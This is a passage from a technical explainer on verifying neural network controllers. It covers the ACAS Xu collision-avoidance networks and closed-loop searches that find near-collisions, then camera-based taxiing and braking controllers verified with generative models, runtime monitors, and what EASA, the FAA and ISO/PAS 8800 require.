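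This table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a problem for certified aircraft computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) describes how neural networks can approximate it in a thousandth of the space. There are 45 networks, one for each pairing of the five possible previous advisories with nine values of the vertical time. Each network takes the other five inputs and outputs one score per advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, with 13,305 weights and biases in total, so all 45 fit into about 2.4 megabytes at four bytes per number.

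Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) write in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that the standardised controller, developed by the standards group RTCA SC-147, reads its advisories from lookup tables. They present the networks as an alternative design. Katz, Moss and colleagues mention neural compression only as something that recent work has explored. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes two related sets of open-source networks, HCAS and VCAS, as proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes. The failures described below are therefore those of a research prototype.

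The prototype also lacks several parts of the full system. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues, ACAS X coordinates its advice with the other aircraft's system and averages the costs over several possible states, because sensors are imprecise. The 45 networks receive one exact state. They advise only turns, while ACAS Xu can also advise climbing or descending.

### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks when they introduced Reluplex. These are three of them, with angles in radians:

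| | Property 1 | Property 3 | Property 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 0 to 60,760 |
| Direction of intruder | any | −0.06 to 0.06 | any |
| Intruder's relative heading | any | 3.10 to π | any |
| Ownship speed (feet per second) | 1,145 to 1,200 | 980 to 1,200 | 100 to 1,200 |
| Intruder speed (feet per second) | 0 to 60 | 960 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 |
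| Required output | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | Neither strong turn has the lowest score |
| Networks tested | 45 | 42 | 1 |

Property 1 is an upper bound on one output, the score for "clear of conflict", which should be low when the intruder is far away and slow. Proving this bound doesn't prove that the network chooses "clear of conflict", because another advisory could score lower. The property applies to a box of inputs that covers about 1/5,000 of the network's input space.

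Property 3 describes an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. It compares outputs by requiring at least one turn to score lower than "clear of conflict" for every input in the box. A turn in the wrong direction can satisfy this requirement. Property 7 applies when the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for a long time, and it covers the whole operating range of one network.

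Some violations revealed a problem with the property rather than the network. Property 2 uses the same box as property 1 and requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour is acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. If that advisory was a turn, "clear of conflict" can score badly even when the intruder is far away.

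Property 8 says that with a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network should either repeat that advice or declare the conflict clear. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither and its advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it.

### Ten days in 2017, two minutes each in 2026

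Katz and colleagues tested the ten properties with 171 queries, each pairing one property with one network. Reluplex settled 166 of them in about ten days of computing. Property 1 took almost half of that time and timed out on four networks, and Property 7 timed out on the one network it was tested on. Properties 3 and 4, which have much smaller input boxes, took an average of 11 and 5 minutes per network. The slowest successful proof took 50 hours and showed that one network outputs "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is far enough away in certain directions.

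The 2026 verification competition used the same ten properties but checked the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 queries. Ladner and colleagues set a limit of 116 seconds for each. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT settled all of them, including property 7, with the same results: 139 hold and 47 do not. The proof that took Reluplex 50 hours now takes less than two minutes, which is at least 1,500 times faster, partly because of newer hardware. Even SuperSimple, which doesn't split cases, settled 92 queries.

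### From one advisory to a whole encounter

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning each concerns a single evaluation of a network. Avoiding a collision is a closed-loop property because it depends on how the networks and the aircraft affect each other over time. The system runs once per second, and each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the next inputs. The advisory also determines which of the 45 networks runs next.

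A controller's output range isn't enough to determine how it behaves in a closed loop, where each output affects the next input. Suppose a vehicle is x metres to the right of a line, with x between −5 and 5, and a controller moves it u metres to the right every second. The controllers u = −x/5 and u = x/5 both have the output range [−1, 1]. The first reduces the vehicle's distance from the line by 20% every second, while the second increases it by 20%, so a vehicle that starts 1 metre from the line is more than 5 metres away after nine seconds.

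Property 3 has a similar weakness. In its box, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet within a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 22 feet. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally without vertical separation. If the aircraft are at the same altitude and the intruder flies straight, every state in the box leads to a near mid-air collision, whatever the network advises.

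Proving property 3 is still useful, because if the property failed, the system could tell an aircraft to keep flying towards an intruder directly ahead. But a safety argument also requires showing that the earlier advisories keep the aircraft out of that box.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether aircraft guided by the 45 networks can collide. They made assumptions that favour the system:

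- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed, and follows every advisory exactly and at once.
- The sensors make no errors.
- The encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, about 10 nautical miles, which is the limit of the system's range.

A real system has to handle much more than these assumptions cover, so a proof of safety under them would be only a first step. A collision under them is stronger evidence of a flaw in the system, because neither sensor noise nor a slow pilot can explain it.

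The method changes the controller by rounding the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before they reach the network. The first attempt used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. All states that round to the same values give the network the same input, so one evaluation gives the advisory for all of them. The rounding leaves no gaps between samples, so the proof needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor bounds on individual neurons. The method works for networks of any size or type, as long as they have few inputs.

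Bak and Tran then search backwards, because the set of near-collisions is much smaller than the set of all possible encounters:

1. Divide the near-collision states into small pieces, and take one piece together with the last advisory, say "strong right".
2. Compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier if the ownship was making that turn.
3. For each of the five advisories that could have come before, run the matching network on every rounded state in that region. Keep the states for which it advises "strong right".
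4. Repeat from the states that remain.

If the backward search runs out of states, nothing leads to that piece and it is safe. If the search reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, it has found a path from a permitted start to a near-collision. The first attempt had 1,267,200 pieces, one for each combination of 4 positions, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories, and 2 altitude cases. In one altitude case the aircraft stay at the same altitude, and in the other the time until they lose vertical separation counts down.

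A path found in this way may exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran rerun it from the same starting state with the original networks and no rounding. If there is no near-collision, they halve one of the rounding steps and search again. They prove that this process eventually either finds a near-collision in the original system or proves the rounded system safe, though in the second case the original system could still be unsafe.

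### The turn back into the intruder's path

The search usually found a path in less than a minute, and the original networks also produced near-collisions when Bak and Tran replayed the starting states.

In one case the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range might solve this.

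In a second, more worrying case, the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second (about 750 miles per hour), while the ownship flies at 114 feet per second at the same altitude and is already moving away from the intruder's path. For seven seconds the networks advise "clear of conflict". Then, with the intruder still 54,540 feet away, they advise a weak right turn, and they keep the ownship turning right for the next 54 seconds. This turns it almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft come within 254 feet of each other. With the starting position and speeds that Bak and Tran list, they would have passed about 4,260 feet apart if both had flown straight.

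Katz and colleagues had proved properties 3 and 4 for all five networks that can run when the aircraft are at the same altitude. Property 4 also forbids "clear of conflict" for an intruder directly ahead, but it applies when the intruder is flying away more slowly than the ownship. The proofs are correct, and they are consistent with the near-collision because neither property covers an intruder that comes from behind.

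Another failure probably comes from how the system represents angles. The intruder flies at only 390 feet per second, and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. Shortly before the near-collision, the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, and the measured direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The intruder's position has hardly changed, but the network's input has moved from one end of its range to the other, and the advice switches from "weak left" to "strong right". An open-loop check could compare the advice at −180 and 180 degrees, but none of the ten properties includes this comparison.

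Bak and Tran don't report running these encounters with the original table, so they don't show whether the compression caused the failures. The table's designers may have accepted some failures to reduce the number of alerts.

### Speeds at which the rounded system is safe

Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next considered only ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They used finer steps of 250 feet and 50 feet per second and kept the intruder's full speed range. The search covered 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors and found no path to a near-collision. This proves the rounded system safe at those speeds, under the same assumptions.

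The proof covers only ownship speeds of about 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (680 to 820 miles per hour), the fastest part of the permitted range of 100 to 1,200 feet per second. Bak and Tran also check for near-collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide near-collision zone in less than half a second, between two checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

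The proof also applies only if engineers build the rounding into the controller, which could be a reasonable design. The rounded controller behaves like a large lookup table, except that a small network computes each entry when the system needs it. Rounding usually makes a controller perform slightly worse, but it makes the proof much easier.

At ownship speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system was no longer safe, and after further refinement the search also found a failure in the original system. The ownship flew at 964 feet per second and the vertical separation ran out after 75 seconds, when the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart. This counts as a near-collision by only 1.5 feet, so it is weaker evidence of danger than the turn into the intruder's path. (The two papers also list different vertical times for the sixth group of networks, 40 seconds in one and 50 in the other,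 which affects when the system switches networks in such an encounter.)

### Millions of simulations

Designers usually test collision avoidance systems by simulating many encounters and comparing the number of near-collisions with and without the system. Katz, Moss and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it and about 62 if both do. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it, as in the tail chase above.

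Bak and Tran cite an earlier evaluation of the compressed networks, which used 1.5 million simulated encounters and estimated the probability of a near-collision at about 1 in 10,000. Those simulations included sensor noise and manoeuvring aircraft, so they couldn't show whether a given failure came from the noise or from the advice. Bak and Tran ran the same number of encounters under their own ideal assumptions, with starting angles and speeds drawn evenly from the full operating range. They repeated this 100 times for each altitude case:

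| | Same altitude | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe paths per 1.5 million runs, on average | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in an unsafe path, simulation | 452.3 feet per second | 343.0 feet per second |
| Fastest ownship in an unsafe path, backward search | 881.6 feet per second | 964.1 feet per second |

With changing altitude, an average of 0.07 unsafe paths per batch over 100 batches means about seven in 150 million runs. At least 93 of the batches found none, so an engineer who ran only one would probably have concluded that the system was safe. These failures are rarer because the aircraft must also lose vertical separation while they are close horizontally.

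A single batch of simulations at the same altitude would have shown that failures exist, but not how widely they occur. In the unsafe simulations, the ownship flew at an average of 133 feet per second and the intruder at 998. The slowest intruder in these simulations flew at 927.6 feet per second, but the backward search found a failure with an intruder flying at 390.1. Someone who had only the simulations might have concluded that the system was safe whenever the intruder flew below 900 feet per second.

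The backward search doesn't estimate how often a failure would occur in real traffic. For example, an unmanned aircraft flying at 78 miles per hour may almost never meet an intruder flying at 750. Drawing speeds evenly from a range doesn't estimate that frequency either. Simulations based on recorded traffic are better for estimating the overall risk, but they are less suited than the backward search to finding the conditions in which the system fails.

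### Other closed-loop proofs

Other researchers have used the original networks without rounding and computed forwards from the start of an encounter. Clavière and colleagues combine outer bounds on the networks' outputs with outer bounds on the aircraft's motion, which covers every moment of the encounter, including those between control steps. Their ACAS Xu study fixes the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second, keeps both aircraft at the same altitude, and starts when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet. According to Bak and Tran, forward methods for these networks had covered only specific scenarios with small sets of starting states.

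An earlier proof for the simpler Horizontal CAS networks, which have half as many neurons per layer, also fixed both aircraft's speeds, at 200 and 185 feet per second, and took 227 processor hours. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute, or at most 2.2 processor hours on their server. However, their proof assumes that there are no sensor errors, inexact turns or delayed pilots, all of which the Horizontal CAS method can allow for.

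More recent work turns closed-loop safety back into an output range problem by bounding the system's next state instead of the controller's command. For the first of the two simple controllers above, the next position is x − x/5 = 0.8x, so if x is between −5 and 5, the next position is between −4 and 4. Bounding this one step is enough to prove that a vehicle that starts within 5 metres of the line always stays within 5 metres of it. For the second controller, the next position can be 6 metres from the line, so the proof fails.

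For more complicated systems, the safe region may have an irregular shape, and researchers train a second network, called a safety certificate, to describe it. A verifier then has to prove that the region contains no forbidden states and that a system inside it will still be there after the next step. The cersyve benchmark in the 2026 competition uses this approach. Each of its 12 networks combines a certificate, a controller and a model of the physical system, so that an ordinary verifier can check them together. In Ladner and colleagues' results, the tools that settled every case verified six networks and found violations in the other six.

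These systems have few state variables. A certificate for ACAS Xu would probably be harder to find, because it would also have to remain valid as the system switches among 45 networks. A proof that uses a certificate also depends on how well the model describes the real system. Another of the competition's benchmarks, on the stability of a simulated quadrotor, replaces the equations of flight with a small ReLU network trained to approximate the drone's motion. A proof for that benchmark applies to the real drone only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

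## Driving, taxiing and what regulators ask for

The collision avoidance networks in the previous section take five numbers as input. A network that steers a taxiing aircraft or brakes a car often takes a camera image instead. Its output is still a physical quantity whose extremes matter, such as a steering angle, a braking command or the estimated distance to the car ahead. Researchers have computed bounds on all three. The input set is harder to define for images than for five numbers, because no formula separates the images a camera can produce from those it can't.

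### Controllers that read a few measurements

If a controller reads speeds, distances and angles, its input set is a box whose limits engineers can take from the vehicle's operating range. ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition in which tools verify such controllers together with the equations of motion. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools handled 12 problems.

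One of these problems is adaptive cruise control. The network has five layers of 20 neurons and sets the car's acceleration from its speed, the distance to the car ahead and three other inputs. The car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind a slightly faster car, which then slows down. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at the starting speed. All four tools proved that it does, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. But the proof covers only a small part of motorway driving, because the starting speeds span just 0.2 metres per second.

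Results on the other problems varied:

| Problem | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple car model, starting from a square 0.05 wide | Reach a target region within 10 seconds | Three tools proved it |
| Airplane with 12 state variables | Keep sideways position and angles within limits for 2 seconds | Three tools found a violation |
| Docking spacecraft | Stay below a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | No tool settled it |

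The verification result can also depend on how often the controller acts, even when the network and its output range stay the same. Three tools proved that a network keeps a pendulum within its limits when the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, modeled the same network as responding continuously and found a violation.

Here too, the way a controller is trained affects how long it takes to verify. For a small robot that has to avoid an obstacle, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of inputs.

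### Why a camera's input set is hard to write down

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) consider the requirement that a network should recognise every image of a car 5 metres ahead as showing a car 5 metres ahead. Those images depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road, so nobody can describe the set with a list of inequalities. Geometric models of a camera can describe the set for simple scenes, but Cai and colleagues consider them unsuitable for complex ones.

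The usual substitute, a box around one photograph, can cover too little or too much. If a painted line on a runway shifts sideways by one pixel, some pixels change from white to black, and a limit of a few brightness levels per pixel excludes that change. If we raise the limit until it allows the change, the box contains every possible image. For greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels with 256 brightness levels, that is about 10³⁰⁸ images, nearly all of which look like noise. An engineer can learn almost nothing about how a network behaves on a runway from its output range over all of them.

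### A generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates the images. They studied a controller that keeps a Cessna 208B on a runway while it taxis at 5 metres per second. From an 8 × 16 image, the controller estimates the distance p from the centreline in metres and the heading error θ in degrees. It then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. With perfect estimates, the angle would stay within ±11.8 degrees as long as p and θ were both within ±10.

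The method has five steps:

1. Collect 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each labelled with the aircraft's position and heading.
2. Train a generative adversarial network, or GAN. It consists of a generator, which draws an image for a given position and heading, and a discriminator, which tries to tell the drawings from the simulator's images. The generator also takes two latent variables, numbers that stand for everything else that can vary, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible.
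3. Connect the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network has only four inputs: position, heading and the two latent variables.
4. Divide the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, compute the lowest and highest steering commands over all permitted latent values.
5. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next, and repeat.

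Step 4 is output range estimation, which Katz, Corso and colleagues solved with branch and bound to a tolerance of 0.0001. They first had to copy the generator into a simpler ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, because most verifiers could not handle the original design.

They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards, which probably don't have enough room to turn. For all starts within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of straight ahead, the set of reachable states shrank within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre.

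Cai and colleagues later obtained tighter results for the same aircraft. The earlier bounds were loose partly because the analysis computed the range of commands first and then applied it to every position in the cell. For the first simple controller in the previous section, adding the range of commands (−1 to 1) to the range of positions (−5 to 5) gives a next position between −6 and 6, although the true range is −4 to 4. Cai and colleagues bounded position and command together and also joined two consecutive steps into one larger network. The final region around the centreline shrank from 661 cells to 240.

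Ladner and colleagues describe networks from the 2026 verification competition in which a generator produces an image of a car ahead at a chosen distance and a second network estimates that distance from the image. Each property lets the chosen distance and four latent variables vary slightly, and requires the estimate to stay within an interval slightly wider than the range of the chosen distance. The best two tools settled 20 of the 21 cases, proving 8 and finding violations in 12. Either network could cause a violation, because the generator may have placed the car at the wrong distance.

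### Emergency braking, cell by cell

Cai and colleagues also studied a car that must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The controller receives a 32 × 32 pixel image 20 times a second. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells, and tried to prove for each cell that the car never hits the vehicle.

Analysing one control step at a time did not prove a single cell safe, even for a car that was far from the obstacle and barely moving. Each cell is 0.6 metres long. A car at 0.3 metres per second moves 1.5 centimetres between commands, but if that takes it over a cell boundary, the method has to treat the whole next cell as reachable. After enough steps, the cells treated as reachable extend to the obstacle. Joining three steps into one network reduced the problem, but 3,868 cells remained undecided.

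Sending commands less often also helped. At five commands a second, only 3.5% of the cells were undecided, although the controller performed slightly worse.

In September 2026, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) determined whether each cell was safe. The study first simulates every cell, then tries several kinds of proof on those without a crash. One kind, which works backwards from the collision, proved that more than half of the safe cells were safe.

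| Study | Images | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Greyscale | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Greyscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The two greyscale rows use the same generator, and their counts of cells with crashes differ by one. Cai and colleagues had run 5,000 simulations from each cell, so all 5,000 missed a crash in one cell. Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells in the last row.

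Most of the crashes would happen whatever the network did, because the car is already too close to stop. In the model, the car slows by at most 7.93 metres per second every second, so from 20 metres per second it needs at least 25 metres to stop. States too close for even full braking make up about 32% of the grid's area, and most of the cells with crashes lie there.

### What a generator covers and leaves out

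These proofs hold for the images the generator can produce, which may not include everything a real camera would capture. Katz, Corso and colleagues measured this gap by computing the distance from each training image to the nearest image their generator can produce. One version of the generator did badly because it produced only the stretches between centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered images of the dashes.

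The measurement can't detect conditions that are also missing from the training images. All 10,000 images show the same 200 metres of runway, and Katz, Corso and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

A generator can also produce images that no camera would capture. Katz, Corso and colleagues narrowed the range of their latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because the outer values often caused visual defects, which can make a safe controller appear unsafe.

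For their colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a world model whose latent variables correspond to physical quantities, such as lighting. An engineer can then specify a range of lighting conditions, which is impossible when the latent variables have no known meaning. The world model also reproduced unseen images better than the earlier colour GAN, scoring 0.823 compared with the GAN's 0.489 on a structural similarity measure where 1 means identical. It has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the GAN.

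But the analysis lets the latent variables take new values at every step, so the proof has to cover light that changes 20 times a second. The controller might fail under such flicker even if it is safe in ordinary light. All the images come from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the model to a real camera.

### The distance to real driving systems

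Verified driving systems are much simpler than the systems in cars on the road. The controllers in ARCH-COMP have at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. The braking system takes larger inputs, 32 × 32 images, but an ordinary one-megapixel camera produces images with about a thousand times as many pixels.

The braking problem also has only two state variables, distance and speed. A third, such as the speed of the vehicle ahead, would multiply the number of cells by 100 if we divided it as finely. If each cell took as long to verify, the greyscale proof would take about 104,000 GPU-hours, or 12 years on one GPU. Real traffic involves many vehicles that change lanes, brake and turn.

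More accurate networks can be harder to verify as well. Akinwande and colleagues tried three networks for estimating distance from the colour images and gave each proof about ten GPU-hours:

| Network that estimates distance | Parameters | Average error | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.384 m | 120 |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 0.383 m | 55 |
| Larger attention network | 1.73 million | 0.166 m | 10 |

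The attention networks use the mechanism behind transformers, and verifiers still compute loose bounds for that mechanism. The full colour result in the earlier table uses a convolutional network, because a proof with the larger attention network would have taken much longer. Verifiers have handled much larger image classifiers, but only for small changes to individual photographs.

### Why not just clip the output?

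An engineer can limit a network's steering commands without estimating its output range. One line of code can replace every command above 12 degrees with 12 degrees. This method, called clipping, works for a network of any size and needs no description of the input set. It is probably the better solution if the only danger is that a command might damage an actuator.

However, clipping limits only the size of a command, and a command within the limits can still be wrong for the situation. The braking controller's output is already clipped to between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking). Suppose the car is 30 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second. Full braking stops it in 25 metres. A command of 0.5 is also within the limits, but the car would then need 38 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle.

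Steering has the same problem. If the taxiing aircraft is 9 metres from the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the correct command is 6.7 degrees towards the centre. If the network gets the side of the centreline wrong, it commands 6.7 degrees towards the edge. If that angle is held, the aircraft leaves the runway in less than two seconds. A limit of 12 degrees does not prevent this, because 6.7 degrees is within it.

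To rule out such errors, we need bounds that depend on the input. For example, whenever the aircraft is 8 to 10 metres from the centreline and pointing within 2 degrees of straight ahead, it must steer towards the centre. Checking this is again an output range problem, but over a smaller set of inputs.

One of the competition's benchmarks tests bounds of this kind on the taxiing network. Each property requires the output to stay within a fixed margin of a linear function of the inputs, so the permitted interval moves with the aircraft's position and heading. In Ladner and colleagues' results, nine tools settled all 60 cases, proving 59 properties and finding one violated.

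### Monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor is a program that watches the system while it runs and intervenes when something looks wrong. Its response can also depend on the situation. On a car whose radar measures distance reliably, a simple monitor could order full braking whenever the measured distance is no more than the shortest stopping distance plus the distance the car covers before the next check. At 20 metres per second and 20 checks a second, this threshold is about 26 metres. In the braking model above, the rule prevents every collision that is still avoidable when the monitor starts, whatever the network does. The proof takes a few lines of algebra.

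This is a strong argument for monitors, especially when networks are too large to verify. An engineer can verify a simple backup controller and let the network drive only while the backup could still take over safely. The network's size is then limited only by the computer it runs on.

The approach depends on a trustworthy measurement and a safe fallback. If the only distance estimate comes from the camera network, the monitor shares its errors, and it will not brake in time when the network puts an obstacle at 40 metres that is actually at 26. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop safely, but a car that brakes hard without reason on a motorway may cause a collision, and an aircraft in flight can't stop. Bounds on the network's output could help by showing for which inputs the monitor would never have to intervene.

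Other monitors use out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether an input resembles the training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft, include such detection in the safety assessment of a network that spots other air traffic. A detector could also warn when a camera image differs from everything a generator can produce, so that the proof no longer applies. But the detector can make mistakes, and engineers usually estimate its error rate from tests.

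### What regulators and standards ask for

EASA is writing general guidance on machine learning before it approves the first applications. Its proposal NPA 2025-07, a response to the European Union's AI Act, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2). A network that steers an aircraft without human supervision would go beyond both levels. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation.

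The amount of evidence regulators ask for depends on the system's role. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it classifies AI systems by their level of authority and adjusts its requirements to the systems' effect on safety. A network that recommends maintenance dates should therefore need less evidence than one that steers.

In a paper for civil aviation authorities, EASA lists what it expects as evidence that a system works safely within its declared operating conditions. The list includes verification and validation, robustness testing, performance monitoring and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. Formal proofs are not on the list, although verification can include them. EASA generally leaves the choice of tools to the applicant, so a proven output range can count as evidence but is not a general requirement.

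EASA also examined the use of formal proofs for machine learning in a 2023 report with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. Collins contributed a benchmark to the verification competition, with networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Some of its properties are simple output range problems, which require the estimated life to lie within a given interval whenever the readings lie within given limits. According to Ladner and colleagues, seven tools settled all 62 cases in the benchmark, proving 45 properties and finding violations of 17.

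The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has instead started with individual applications, working out the requirements for a new technology with each applicant through issue papers. These papers record the open questions in a certification project and how the FAA and the applicant resolve them. The evidence required therefore depends on the project. An applicant can offer a proven output range, but no general rule requires one.

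For cars, the main international document on AI safety is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which can precede a full standard, and manufacturers follow it voluntarily. Those that do build an assurance argument, a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable, with evidence for each step. A proven bound can support one step. For the braking system, the proof would show that the car stops in time for every image the generator can produce. The manufacturer would still need road tests to show that those images match what the camera records.
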